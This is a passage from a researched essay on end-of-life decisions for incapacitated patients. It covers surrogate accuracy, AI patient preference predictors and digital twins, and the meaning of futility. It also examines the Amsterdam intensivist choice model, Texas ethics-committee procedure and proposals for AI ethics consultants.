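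All these studies used hypothetical illnesses. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates do worse in real cases, when they are frightened and have to absorb medical facts quickly. Even a correct prediction is useful only if somebody acts on it. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, a 2026 review, cites a study across several hospitals in which patients' stated preferences for end-of-life care agreed with the orders in their medical records only 30.2% of the time. A hospital that wants to respect patients' values could probably do more good by correcting such mismatches than by buying a predictor.

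### Whether the preference lasts

The accuracy studies treat the patient's answer on the day as the truth, but some patients would answer differently a year later. A 2014 systematic review by Auriemma, Nguyen and colleagues found that most patients' preferences about end-of-life care stayed the same over time and through changes in health, while a significant minority's changed. Prince and colleagues, who rely on this review, put the stable share at about 70%.

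As a rough illustration, suppose a relative has a 70% chance of correctly recalling whether the woman said yes or no to life support some years ago, and there is a 70% chance that her answer would be the same today. If the two are independent, the relative is right about today's answer only 58% of the time. This is the sum of the 0.7 × 0.7 of cases in which the recollection is correct and her answer hasn't changed, and the 0.3 × 0.3 in which a wrong recollection happens to match her changed answer. The real figure could well be higher, since people who are hard to predict may also be the ones who change their minds.

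Unstable preferences are as much a problem for a written directive or a piece of software as for a daughter's memory of the patient's wishes. Serious illness can also change what a person values, and people who expected to find a disability unbearable sometimes adapt to it. Prince and colleagues therefore argue that a predicted preference should be only one part of the decision, and that the patient's wellbeing should get more weight when the prediction is that she would refuse treatment. That seems right, because a patient who survives may be able to refuse treatment later, but one who dies because of an outdated preference can't correct it.

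### Predicting from other people's answers

Shalowitz and colleagues asked whether a computer could predict a patient's wishes as well as relatives do, without knowing the patient. They imagined a 70-year-old Native American man with a doctorate, severe Alzheimer's disease and pneumonia. A clinician would enter his circumstances and characteristics, and a database would return the share of similar people who would want antibiotics. If 90% would refuse them, that would be strong evidence that he would too.

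No such database existed, so they tested a much cruder method. Surveys suggested that most Americans regard being permanently unable to reason, remember or communicate as no better than death, and that many want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of a state they find acceptable. The researchers turned these findings into one rule for everybody, which predicts that a patient wants treatment if she has at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise that she doesn't.

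The rule used no information about the individual patient, yet on scenarios from the earlier studies it was right in 78.5% of cases, about as often as the surrogates (78.4%). Both figures are above 68%, probably because the scenarios with enough detail to use were also the easier ones.

The test provides less evidence about the 1% figure itself. Many scenarios gave no numbers, only phrases such as "unlikely", so the researchers had the rule predict refusal when the outlook sounded bad and acceptance when it sounded good. They therefore mostly tested whether people want treatment when it is likely to work.

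Still, the rule predicts that the woman on day 4 would want to continue, against the software's recommendation. Her chance of independent life is 8%, and her chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate must be at least as high. A threshold of 1% means valuing recovery at 99 times the harm of trying in vain, whereas a recommendation to stop at 8% assumes a ratio below 11.5. If she resembles the people in those surveys, the software's threshold is far too high for her.

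But she may not resemble them. The review of very old intensive care patients cites a study in which a majority of seriously ill patients rated incontinence, dependence on a breathing or feeding tube, and needing care from others as equal to or worse than death. Someone in that condition may still be able to think and talk. The rule would count her survival as a success even though many of the patients in that study would not.

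The survey-based predictor that Rid and Wendler proposed is meant to deal with such differences. As Funer and Hempeler describe it, the survey would record people's health, general values and relevant experiences, along with facts such as age, religion and education. If a patient lost capacity without leaving instructions, a clinician would enter her characteristics and medical situation, and the model would return a probability that she would want the treatment.

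Rid and Wendler imagined three uses for that probability. It could be an aid to discussion, a weak default that the team follows unless the surrogate objects, or a strong default that the team follows unless there is a compelling reason to think it contradicts the patient's values. The strong default comes close to making the software's prediction final, because the family would have to argue against a presumption about what she would have wanted instead of deciding that themselves.

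### Predicting from the patient's own words

The obvious objection to predicting a woman's preferences from her age and education is that these are not her reasons for choosing a treatment. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues first proposed a personalised predictor in 2024 to meet this objection, and they defend it in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026).

The developers would start with an existing large language model. Ideally, while she still had capacity, the patient would choose which of her emails, blog posts, social media posts and medical records they could use, and perhaps how much each should count. She might also answer questions about imagined treatments, or complete a discrete choice experiment, a survey in which people choose repeatedly between options that differ in several ways. The developers would then fine-tune the model, continuing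 its training on her material until its answers resembled hers. How close the resemblance was would depend on technical choices, such as how many of the model's layers they updated and how many times they ran through the material.

Years later, when the patient was unconscious, doctors would describe her condition to the model and ask what she would choose. The model's output could also include reasons. In one of Earp and colleagues' examples, the reason is that in June 1990 a man called John wrote to a friend whose father had lost the ability to communicate because of a stroke, and ruled out living in that condition himself. The hospital could run the model on its own computers so nobody had to send private letters to an outside company. If John had never given permission, a surrogate might consent for him, or the developers might use only what he had published, though they would expect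 a less accurate result.

As of April 2026, Earp and his colleagues had not completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of this system. The evidence so far comes from simpler models and related tasks.

### What the tests have found

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) is the most direct test. The models' developers included Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who had criticised the personalised predictor in print. They used survey data from 1,811 older people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information likely to be in a health record, and a third also used richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners. The best accuracy was 70.6%, averaged over five rounds in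 which the developers trained the model on most of the sample and tested it on the rest.

The model's 70.6% accuracy is better than that of the partners in the same sample, which is the most important comparison, but hardly higher than the 68% that surrogates achieved in the older studies. As with the stroke drug, it should also be compared with the share of people who gave the more common answer. If 65% of a sample wanted resuscitation (an invented figure), always predicting "yes" would be right 65% of the time, and a model with 70.6% accuracy would add only a little information about individuals.

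Language models have reached about the same level on a different task. Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (2026), gave GPT-4 a sample of a patient's choices between treatments and asked it to predict others. It was right 70.5% of the time in one experiment and 69.9% in another. In a further experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then levelled off. A related 2025 poster by Gonzalez, Reed and Ozdemir, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, describes data of this kind. In it, 50 synthetic patients, derived from real patients' answers, each made 48 choices between two cancer treatments that differed in expected survival, long-term survival, health limitations and cost, so guessing would be right half the time.

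These figures may make the model look better than it is, because much of what it predicted could be what anyone would choose. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, a 2026 poster by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, describes the roughly 70% accuracy of earlier work as a result for average choices in data where patients' preferences were much alike. They considered it still unclear whether a language model could predict the choices of individuals who differ, which is the purpose of a personalised predictor.

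For *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, then showed language models 20 of a person's decisions and asked them to predict more. The examples made little or no systematic difference to the models' accuracy. But a small neural network trained separately for each person on the same examples reached 82% accuracy when people had to choose and 76% when they could also decline to. The 20 decisions evidently contained enough information to tell people apart, but the language models failed to use that information from a prompt. Fine-tuning, which Earp and his colleagues propose, might do better than prompting. Choosing who should get a kidney is also different from deciding about one's own ventilator.

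Researchers outside medicine have gone further by building "digital twins", language models that imitate a particular person from a long record of that person's answers. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that twins built from over 500 answers per person predicted further answers with 71.7% accuracy, or 87.7% of the consistency people showed when asked the same questions twice. A 2024 study that used interviews and surveys reached 86% of participants' own consistency. Earp and colleagues cite what looks like the same result as an accuracy of about 85%, which overstates it because participants did not always repeat their own answers.

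Digital twins can also be wrong in a consistent direction. In one experiment in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), 59% of people agreed to become organ donors, compared with 71% of their twins. Most of the gap came from the version in which people were donors unless they opted out, where 61% of people and 88% of twins accepted the default. Keeping a patient on a ventilator that is already running is also a default. If a predictor had the same weakness, its answer could depend on whether a doctor asked about continuing treatment or stopping it, so developers would need to test both wordings.

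None of these experiments involved fine-tuning a model on a person's own letters and asking it about life support. Earp and colleagues quote a commentator's reply to the sceptics, "let's build them and find out". That is a reasonable research plan, but it doesn't justify a hospital using such a model now.

Even with a good predictor, the hospital would have to choose another threshold. Suppose a well-tested model gave a 70% probability that the woman would refuse further treatment. If a team withdrew life support from ten patients with that result, about three would have wanted to continue treatment. Whether 70% is enough depends on how much worse it is to let someone die against her wishes than to keep treating her against them, and the predictor can't provide that judgement.

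### Preferences and choices

Some critics would object even to a perfect predictor. Funer and Hempeler draw on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who held that an advance directive is "performative, not merely evidentiary". A patient who refuses ventilation in a directive has made a decision and authorised others to act on it, whereas a model that predicts she would have refused only describes her. A will works in the same way. A woman who signs a will leaving her house to her niece has made a gift, and the court carries it out. If she had died without a will, software might correctly predict that she would have chosen her niece, but she would not have made the gift.

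Earp and colleagues accept that respecting autonomy involves more than satisfying preferences, and they rank a patient's directive above any prediction. They reply that the predictor would be used only when there is no directive, and that in those cases a daughter's guess about what her mother would want isn't her mother's choice either. This answers much of the objection, because it shows that the distinction between preferences and choices can't by itself favour relatives over software.

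If the woman appointed her daughter as her proxy, however, letting the daughter decide carries out the woman's own choice, even if the daughter predicts badly. Prince and colleagues similarly argue that if patients would rather have surrogates decide, knowing that surrogates are less accurate, respect for autonomy may rule out the predictor, or at least rule out deferring to it alone. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested that people could state in a directive whether they want a surrogate or a predictor to decide for them. Someone with no close family, or with a family she distrusts, might sensibly choose the software.

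Another objection, from Starke and Jox, is that respecting a patient means understanding the reasoning behind her preference, which takes a rich shared history with her. Earp and colleagues answer with the example of a grandfather who wants no treatment if he is in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery. His family may never understand why he chose that figure, but knowing it still helps them do what he wanted. This is persuasive when the family knows that he said it, but the reasons matter more when a model has inferred the preference, because they are one of the few things a family can check.

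In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) turns this into a dilemma. If the patient's emails contain relevant evidence, the predictor is unnecessary, because people can read the emails themselves, which preserve more context than a model's answer does. If the emails contain none, the predictor is unhelpful or misleading, because it will produce a plausible answer that rests at best on what similar people want.

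John's letter fits her first case exactly. Once somebody has found it, the family can use the letter itself instead of an imitation of John. The dilemma leaves out cases where no single message settles the question but thousands together point one way. The kidney experiment suggests that scattered answers can carry such information, but nobody has yet shown that ordinary correspondence does. Until someone does, software that searched a patient's papers and showed her family the relevant passages would offer most of the benefit with less risk of fabrication.

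### When the text misleads

A personalised predictor can only be as good as its record of the person. Critics object that people tailor what they post on social media to their audience. Earp and colleagues reply that people also perform in conversations about future care, for example by sounding more devout or more devoted to their families than they are, and that developers could use interviews or questionnaires instead of social media. Both replies are fair, but relying on interviews or questionnaires gives up some of the idea's appeal, which was to help people who had never answered questions about dying, and someone willing to complete a long questionnaire could complete an advance directive.

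*Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that medical records often under-document the preferences of marginalised patients. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, which the paper attributes to historical mistrust and cultural differences. A model trained on such orders could not distinguish a considered wish for treatment from a fear that doctors would give up too soon.

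Developers also have to decide what the model should learn to predict. In a post for BMJ's blogs, a team planning an assistant for resuscitation decisions described how hard it was to choose between the resuscitation status the patient had, the one she would have wanted, and the one she and a doctor would have agreed on after discussion. Hospitals routinely record only the first. Because orders seldom matched stated preferences in the study above, a model trained on orders might predict them very accurately and still be poor at predicting what patients want.

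When there is little personal material from the patient, the model may reproduce opinions common in its original training text. Earp and colleagues treat this as a technical problem that better fine-tuning could solve. They may be right, but a family would have no way to notice the problem, because an answer drawn from the internet can read as fluently as one drawn from the patient's own letters.

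### What it does to the family

*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* is based on interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for someone else, and 21 of them supported the idea of a predictor. The other five said they would not use one because they had done what they thought was best for the patient and had not tried to work out what the patient would have chosen. Many interviewees put surrogates' control over how decisions were made ahead of even the patient's preferences. They also feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care, or that the models would be biased against minority groups.

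Surrogates describe stress, guilt and lasting doubt about whether they decided correctly. Earp and colleagues hope that a prediction drawn from the patient's own words would make them feel less alone with the decision. But a prediction could also give them more reason to feel guilty, for example if a son keeps his father on a ventilator after a computer predicts an 80% chance that his father would refuse it. Shalowitz and colleagues found in 2007 that the few existing studies did not show whether deciding was on balance a burden or a benefit to families. Funer and Hempeler list the effect of predictors on the burden on surrogates as still disputed.

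Funer and Hempeler mention a proposal to go beyond helping relatives and give an "autonomy algorithm" authority over them when the patient has no legally authorised surrogate, provided it performs well enough. Mora-Delgado and colleagues include "the algorithmic surrogate" among the failures they want developers of end-of-life software to guard against. Critics quoted by Earp and colleagues say that a predictor used to challenge relatives, or to settle quarrels between them, should be demonstrably more accurate than they are, which seems about right. For a patient with no relatives, a predictor that was only as accurate as relatives are would still be a gain.

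A prediction can also displace a family less obviously, if they see it before they speak. A daughter may come to the meeting half-remembering something her mother said in the car, but she has little reason to mention it if a screen already shows an answer. *Patient preference predictors revisited*, which discusses intensive care for brain injuries, criticises existing models for ignoring the setting, the timing and the relationships involved, and her memory may be what the model lacks. The team can easily prevent this by asking the family what they remember, and writing it down, before anyone consults the predictor. They can then show the family the prediction together with the passages it is based on, and discuss any specific points where it conflicts with what the family remembered.

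A predictor might do more good while the patient can still decide for herself. Funer and Hempeler describe a resuscitation tool that shows the patient what share of similar people would choose resuscitation when the chance of leaving hospital alive is above 30%. She can then agree, disagree or think about it. Others have suggested letting a personalised predictor draft an advance directive for the patient to correct. Once she has read, corrected and signed the draft, it records her own choice, so the objection about preferences and choices no longer applies.

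### Patients who never had a preference

A newborn with a failing bowel has no past values for a relative to remember or a model to learn. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that decisions for children without any capacity, including older children with severe cognitive disabilities, should rest on best interests. Parents have an important role in judging those interests, but they usually may not make a choice expected to cause serious harm.

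Wilkinson and his colleagues ask whether software could predict what a child will come to prefer. They think it might be most useful for older children with some ability to decide. Their example, based on a British case from 2008, is a 12-year-old called Hannah. Treatment for leukaemia had damaged her heart, and her doctors thought she would die within months without a transplant, which she refused. The real girl later changed her mind, and at 18 she said she was glad she had. If her doctors had known this in advance, they would have had a reason to try harder to persuade her, or possibly to overrule her.

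But a future preference can't substitute for a past one. Substituted judgement respects someone who once governed her own life, and Hannah had not yet done so. The decision may also create the preference that later seems to justify it, a difficulty that Wilkinson and colleagues call self-reinforcing. The newborn is an extreme case, because if the doctors give only comfort care, there will never be an adult to be glad or sorry about the choice. A model that predicted the grown child's opinion would therefore be predicting it only for the case in which surgeons operated and the child survived.

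Accounts from people who grew up with too little bowel are still valuable, because they can correct doctors and parents who assume that such a life must be miserable or who underestimate how hard it is. But these accounts show how such lives tend to go, and the adults around the baby have to decide what that means for this baby. If they can't agree, they can't settle the disagreement by finding out what the patient would have wanted, and it may have to go to a committee or a court.

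## Deciding by professional consensus, committee, court or fixed rule

Families and doctors can disagree about treating adults as well as newborns. The daughter of the woman on day 4 may insist on continuing when the doctors want to stop. Doctors in that position usually call further treatment futile, meaning that its chance of working is too low, or its result would be too poor, to justify giving it. But doctors disagree with each other about futility, and European intensive care units differ markedly by region in how often they withhold or withdraw treatment. If the outcome depends partly on who is on duty, there is a case for taking the decision away from any single person and making the hospital justify it to others. It could do so through the agreed view of the profession, a committee, a court or a rule written in advance.

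### What doctors mean by "futile"

Prince and colleagues reviewed the debate and found several meanings of futility. One is quantitative futility, where a treatment is too unlikely to bring a net benefit or the benefit would be too small. The hospital again has to choose a threshold, but any cut-off, whether 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%, is arbitrary. A patient who will otherwise certainly die may also reasonably want a treatment that hardly ever works.

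Treatment is qualitatively futile when it might work but would leave the patient with too poor a quality of life. Prince and colleagues give the example of surgery for a blocked bowel in a permanently unconscious patient, who would remain unconscious even if the surgery cleared the blockage. Most people would probably accept that example. Agreeing about a patient who would be awake but unable to live alone is much harder.

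Some ethicists think that both ideas distract from the strongest reason for stopping treatment, which is that it costs too much or that another patient needs it more. Doctors don't always distinguish this reason from futility, and sometimes tell a family that nothing more can help when the main reason is expense.

The word "futile" therefore hides which argument the doctor is making. An 8% chance of independent life is eight times the highest of those cut-offs, so a doctor who calls the woman's treatment futile probably isn't relying on the odds alone. Either the doctor thinks most of the lives she might survive to lead are not worth living, or someone else needs the bed. Her daughter could answer the first argument with what she knows of her mother, but not if the doctor says only that treatment is futile.

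Some hospitals have given up on defining futility and instead let a committee decide whether a treatment is futile. Critics say this only passes the decision from one set of doctors to another.

### The Amsterdam system

Intensive care doctors at two Amsterdam hospitals have tried to quantify the profession's view with a system that models what other doctors would do. Patrick Thoral and colleagues described it in July 2026 in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*.

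Six intensivists and two specialists in choice modelling listed considerations that doctors weigh when deciding whether to withdraw life support. After a pilot, they settled on twelve. These include the patient's age, frailty on admission, expected heart, lung, kidney and brain impairment after intensive care, and whether the patient or family would find future physical disability acceptable.

They then invited 75 intensivists and fellows (doctors training in the specialty), and 36 completed the experiment. Each considered 25 hypothetical patients and chose whether to continue life support, continue it for a one-week trial, or withdraw it, for a total of 900 choices.

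Thoral and colleagues fitted a multinomial logit model to those choices. The model gives each option a score, which is a constant plus a weight for each consideration multiplied by its level. Withdrawal always scores zero, so the other two scores measure how much more attractive continuing or a trial is than withdrawing. If V₁ is the score for continuing and V₂ the score for a trial, the predicted shares are

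continue = e^V₁ / (e^V₁ + e^V₂ + 1)

trial = e^V₂ / (e^V₁ + e^V₂ + 1)

withdraw = 1 / (e^V₁ + e^V₂ + 1)

Take an invented patient of 70 who is not improving. Before this illness he was mildly frail and could expect to live more than five years. Doctors expect him to leave intensive care with mild heart failure (class II on the New York Heart Association scale), moderate lung impairment, and slight to moderate neurological disability (2–3 on the modified Rankin scale). Everything else is at the lowest level on the form, which means that he should need only a few more weeks in intensive care, his suffering is limited, and he or his family might accept physical disability. The published weights give these scores:

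| | Continue | Time-limited trial |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 7.280 | 3.550 |
| Not improving (instead of deteriorating) | +1.250 | +0.282 |
| Age 70 | −3.700 | −1.942 |
| Frailty 3–4 | −1.080 | −0.320 |
| Prior life expectancy over 5 years | +0.974 | +0.682 |
| Heart impairment, class II | −0.849 | −0.218 |
| Moderate lung impairment | −1.330 | −0.396 |
| Neurological disability, 2–3 | −0.700 | −0.259 |
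| **Score** | **1.845** | **1.379** |

The three shares come from dividing e^1.845 (about 6.33), e^1.379 (about 3.97) and 1 by their sum, about 11.30. The screen would show that about 56% of intensivists would continue, 35% would try another week, and 9% would withdraw.

If his wife says that he would most likely find the expected physical disability unacceptable, the score for continuing falls by 3.28 and the score for a trial by 1.94. The shares become 13% for continuing, 32% for a trial and 55% for withdrawal, so withdrawal goes from the least popular choice to the most popular, even though his physical condition is the same. At least in this experiment, then, the doctors' consensus is largely to follow what the family says the patient would accept. If his wife is wrong about him, as surrogates are in about a third of cases, the professional consensus will be wrong too.

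The system can also show doctors influences on their choices that they hadn't noticed. In the planning sessions, doctors said the expected length of stay would influence them, but it made no detectable difference to their choices. Age mattered more than the researchers had expected. With the first set of family values, changing the same man's age from 70 to 85 raises the predicted share for withdrawal from 9% to 29%, while making his neurological disability severe raises it only to 14%. A hospital that saw those figures might want to discuss whether it wants to give a fifteen-year age difference that much weight.

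### What agreement among doctors is worth

Thoral and colleagues warn that their system may reinforce majority opinion. They chose to show percentages instead of a recommendation partly for this reason, and they ask doctors to consider minority views. Large studies of peer pressure on end-of-life decisions are lacking, but Thoral and colleagues cite a study of doctors' professional networks that suggests at least a modest effect.

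The warning could be stronger, because the patients were hypothetical and the system therefore has no outcomes to show whether the doctors were right. If all 36 doctors were too pessimistic about a particular type of injury, the screen would show near-unanimous support for withdrawal, and their agreement would look like evidence that they were right.

The system also doesn't let a doctor enter a probability, such as the 8% chance that the woman on day 4 will live independently. The doctor has to pick a single expected level of neurological impairment, and the calculation leaves out the other possible outcomes. That is a serious omission for a patient whose case centers on uncertainty about her brain. The hypothetical patients also had no specific diagnosis, which Thoral and colleagues consider a significant limitation.

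Even as a description of opinion, the output is less exact than it looks. The model uses a single set of weights for all doctors, so it can't distinguish a hospital where 9% of doctors would always withdraw from one where every doctor would withdraw 9% of the time. The published measures of fit imply that the model typically gave the option a doctor chose a probability of about 45%, compared with 33% for random guessing. Thoral and colleagues describe this fit as good, as is normal for this kind of model, but it leaves much of what the doctors did unexplained. Fellows also weighed frailty more heavily than specialists did, so the figures depend on which doctors count as peers.

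Knowing what colleagues would do is still a useful warning when a doctor is about to do something unusual and irreversible. If she proposes to withdraw treatment from the 70-year-old and learns that nine in ten colleagues would not, she has good reason to stop and call one of them. His family would also learn that the matter is contested, which a single confident doctor might not have told them. But agreement among colleagues is a poor reason to skip further checks.

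The danger is greater where the law defines futility by the profession's standard, and Thoral and colleagues say many medical societies and the associated laws do this. Under such a law, a lawyer could present "85% of intensivists would withdraw" as proof that treatment was futile, although a questionnaire answered by 36 people can't establish that. The public might also not share the profession's standard. In similar experiments elsewhere, members of the public were more likely than doctors and nurses to choose withdrawal. Thoral and colleagues want to test their own model on the general population and on patients' groups.

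### Who has the last word when talks fail

Countries differ on who decides when a family wants to continue treatment and the doctors don't. Dutch law lets doctors withhold or withdraw treatment that the treating physician considers futile, though guidelines tell them to discuss it with colleagues and the family. Prince and colleagues describe Canada as near the other extreme. Doctors there may not withdraw potentially life-sustaining treatment on their own authority. They must go through conflict resolution with the substitute decision-maker, and either that person or an independent board has final authority.

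Texas lets a hospital stop treatment at the end of an elaborate procedure. The Texas Health and Safety Code's *Procedure if Not Effectuating Directive or Treatment Decision for Certain Patients* (2023) sets out the steps, which apply only to patients who lack capacity or can't communicate. If the attending physician refuses a treatment that the surrogate has asked for, an ethics or medical committee must review the refusal. The physician can't sit on the committee, and life support must continue during the review.

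The surrogate gets at least seven days' written notice of the meeting. The minimum was 48 hours until a 2023 law lengthened it, according to the Texas Medical Association's *Fighting Our Best*. She can bring the patient's close family and up to four other people, including a lawyer or an outside doctor, and can argue her case. She and the clinicians treating the patient then have to leave while the committee deliberates. Afterwards she receives the decision and its reasons in writing.

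If the committee supports the physician, the hospital has to help look for another doctor or hospital willing to treat the patient. It must perform a tracheostomy or insert a feeding tube if that would make another hospital more likely to accept the patient, provided that the operation is medically appropriate and the surrogate consents. After 25 days the hospital no longer has to provide life support, though in most circumstances it must still provide artificial nutrition and fluids. A court can extend the period only if it decides there is a reasonable expectation of finding someone willing to treat the patient. The procedure gives the court no other role, so it doesn't decide whether the committee was right.

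If the woman's doctor gave notice today, on day 4, the committee could meet on day 11, and the hospital would have to keep her on the ventilator for 25 days after that, until day 36, unless the surrogate agreed to shorten the notice. By then the 8% forecast would be badly out of date, and repeated examinations would have shown much more about her brain. The delay is probably the most useful part of the Texas procedure for a patient with an uncertain forecast, although its stated purpose is to find another hospital. But the procedure doesn't require anyone to revisit the prognosis before the 25 days end. A law that made the committee meet again on the last day would turn the wait into a proper time-limited trial.

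The Texas Health and Safety Code also limits the reasons a committee may use. It has to consider the patient's wellbeing but "may not make any judgment on the patient's quality of life". When it decides whether treatment is medically inappropriate, it considers five things:

- whether treatment would prolong the natural process of dying or hasten death
- whether it would cause substantial, irremediable pain that outweighs the benefit
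- whether it would seriously worsen other life-threatening problems
- whether it is consistent with the prevailing standard of care
- whether it goes against the patient's clearly documented wishes

A forecast of "return to independent life" fits badly into this list. If the committee refused treatment because the woman would probably need help to wash and dress, that would look a lot like a judgement on her quality of life. The committee would need a different forecast, such as her chance of surviving at all. A tool like the Amsterdam system, however, would seem directly relevant to the prevailing standard of care, with all the faults just described. Cost isn't on the list, so a committee that was really worried about beds would have to find another reason or leave that concern unstated.

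Critics say such committees lack outside review and clear criteria. The Texas law now supplies criteria but doesn't require any committee member to come from outside the hospital. An independent board of the Canadian kind meets that objection better, but doctors may have to continue treatment they believe is hurting a patient until the board rules.

### Procedures that hospitals rarely use

Texas hospitals seem to make little use of this process. The Code's *Reporting Requirements Regarding Ethics or Medical Committee Processes* requires them to report each case to the state, and Texas Health and Human Services' *Medical Ethics Committee Reporting* (2025) records no reports between September and December 2023. That figure alone proves little, because hospitals have 180 days to report a case and the duty was new. But later reports also show almost no hospitals using the process, according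 to Medical Futility Blog's *Texas Advance Directives Act* (2026), although such disputes are surely as common as ever.

Medical Futility Blog offers four possible explanations. Hospitals may be settling disputes informally, through better communication, mediation and time-limited trials, which it says can resolve 95% of them. Families may give in because they know the hospital will eventually win. Doctors may give in because the procedure is cumbersome and brings bad publicity. Or hospitals may not be reporting their cases properly. Counting committee meetings is not enough to distinguish the first explanation, which would be good news, from the second, which would be alarming.

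Thaddeus Mason Pope, a law professor who specialises in these disputes, thinks doctors usually give in. He told Kusterbeck (2025), in *Clinicians May Not Be Following Hospital Policies on Withdrawing/Withholding Life-Sustaining Treatments*, that many clinicians continue treatment they judge inappropriate because a fair procedure takes more time and energy than they are willing to give. He also thinks most requests for such treatment come from a misunderstanding of the diagnosis or prognosis, and few from a true conflict of values. If so, explaining the forecast clearly would prevent more disputes than improving the committee would.

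Hospital staff don't necessarily follow a policy just because one exists. In a survey that Kusterbeck reports, 92% of hospitals and health systems had a policy on withholding or withdrawing life support. But when researchers interviewed ten intensive care nurses and eight senior doctors, some didn't know that their hospital had one, and others couldn't find it. One nurse described a six-hour search for the right document. Those who knew the policies valued them for guidance and legal protection, but said that they didn't address doctors' own value judgements, such as deciding that a patient's life lacks quality when the patient finds it acceptable. Eighteen interviews can't show how common these problems are, but they suggest that a hospital shouldn't assume staff will consult a committee before following the software just because its policy tells them to.

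### Bringing software into the dispute

Prince and colleagues think AI could help whichever idea of futility a hospital uses. They propose more accurate forecasts for disputes about the odds. For disputes about what the patient would want, they suggest preference predictors and a program that lists where the family and doctors agree, where they differ, and which of their beliefs are factually mistaken. The list seems the most useful, because it needs no new science and would deal with the misunderstandings that Pope considers the usual cause of disputes.

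Prince and colleagues also consider negotiation software. One program, Family Winner, was built for divorces. Each spouse states how much each disputed item matters, and the program divides the items to satisfy both as far as possible. If they reject the result, they rank what is left and try again. This method is harder to apply to the woman's daughter and her doctor, who have only one ventilator to negotiate over. They could still trade over timing, for instance by agreeing to ten more days of treatment in return for a decision at the end of them. Prince and colleagues acknowledge the objection that turning people's values into numbers neglects their emotions. They also cite research suggesting that such tools may suit only people with high emotional intelligence, which a relative at a deathbed may find hard to exercise.

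Another proposal assumes that a family's request deserves respect only within reasonable limits. A hospital would survey its local community about end-of-life treatment, and software would compare each dispute with the results to judge whether the family's position was reasonable. This would at least draw on the views of more people than the hospital's doctors. But a family from a small religious community might find that only 2% of local people shared its view of life support, and that wouldn't make the view unreasonable. Prince and colleagues admit that the line between reasonable and unreasonable disagreement is hard to draw. A hospital could fairly use a survey to protect a family whose view many people shared, but it shouldn't hold a lack of local support against a family.

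Adding software can also turn a two-sided dispute into a three-sided one. Prince and colleagues think that how to handle this depends on the hospital. The forecast with the best record might count most in a hospital that puts medical opinion first. In one that puts the patient's preferences first, a gloomy forecast may matter little, except as something to raise with the family in case they want to reconsider.

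A patient's threshold, the lowest chance of recovery at which she would want treatment, makes it easier to see when the third opinion matters. Suppose the daughter puts her mother's chance of recovery at 30%, the doctor puts it at 15% and the software at 8% (the first two figures are invented). If the mother's threshold was 5%, all three estimates support continuing treatment, and there is no point in arguing over which is correct. If it was 20%, only the daughter's estimate supports continuing, so her estimate is worth arguing about. If it was 10%, only the software's estimate supports stopping. A committee should therefore establish the patient's threshold before asking whose forecast is best.

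The software's recommendation may also match that of one of two doctors who disagree. Kusterbeck (2025), in *Ethicists Expect Difficult Questions on AI Tools to Come Up During Consults*, describes a hypothetical case of this kind by Benjamin Collins of Vanderbilt University Medical Center and his colleagues. Collins asks whether the AI's output is one more piece of data or a tiebreaker. It deserves extra weight only if it draws on information the doctors lack, such as the outcomes of thousands of earlier patients. If the software learned from the choices of similar doctors, it would be repeating one side's opinion, and a family would be wrong to count it as a second vote.

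Collins and his colleagues invented their cases because they found no documented ethics consultation that involved AI. Collins suspects that problems involving AI may arise without reaching ethics consultants. If doctors seldom refer ordinary disputes to a committee, they may be even less likely to refer a disagreement with software.

Prince and colleagues argue that doctors or courts, rather than AI, must keep final responsibility. That leaves open whether a doctor or a court should decide, which is often what the family and the hospital are fighting about.

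### Software as the ethicist

Some researchers would go further and have AI do the work of an ethics consultant. Large hospitals employ clinical ethicists to advise staff and families in hard cases, but small or rural hospitals often can't afford them. Developers would train a program on case descriptions that a group of ethicists had marked permissible or problematic. Staff would then enter the details of a new case and receive a verdict.

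Byrnes and Robinson argue against this in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations* (2025). They use a case, based on a real one, of a 17-year-old who had been HIV-positive since birth and began refusing his antiretroviral drugs during a hospital stay for something minor. The nurses were distressed at the thought of either letting him stop or forcing him to continue. An ethicist explained that forcing a single life-saving dose on a patient can be right, but that these drugs would have to be forced on him twice a day indefinitely and would do him lasting good only if he cooperated. The staff then understood why his case was different and could explain it to his family.

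A program might have reached the same verdict and shown that it gave autonomy more weight than health. Byrnes and Robinson compare this to explaining that a football team won because it scored more points. The staff would need to know why autonomy mattered more for this patient, which Byrnes and Robinson think no current method can explain.

A large language model could write out reasons for the verdict, but Byrnes and Robinson argue that these would not be the reasons that produced it. They imagine an obstetrician who recommends a caesarean because he wants to play golf, then searches the internet for respectable reasons to give the patient. This is a good argument against trusting the program's explanation of how it reached its verdict, but it doesn't show that the reasons are worthless. "The drugs only work if he cooperates" is a sound reason whoever wrote it, and the nurses could check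 it themselves. The greater risk is that a language model could write an equally fluent defence of the opposite verdict. Staff could guard against this by asking for the best case on each side and using both to help them think, without needing the program's verdict.

Byrnes and Robinson also see a dilemma in how much authority to give the program. If staff may ignore it, they will follow it only when they already agree, so it adds nothing. If they must obey it, nobody can overrule it when it is wrong, and even a typing error could decide what happens to a patient. Hiring an ethicist to check its answers would cost the money the program was supposed to save.

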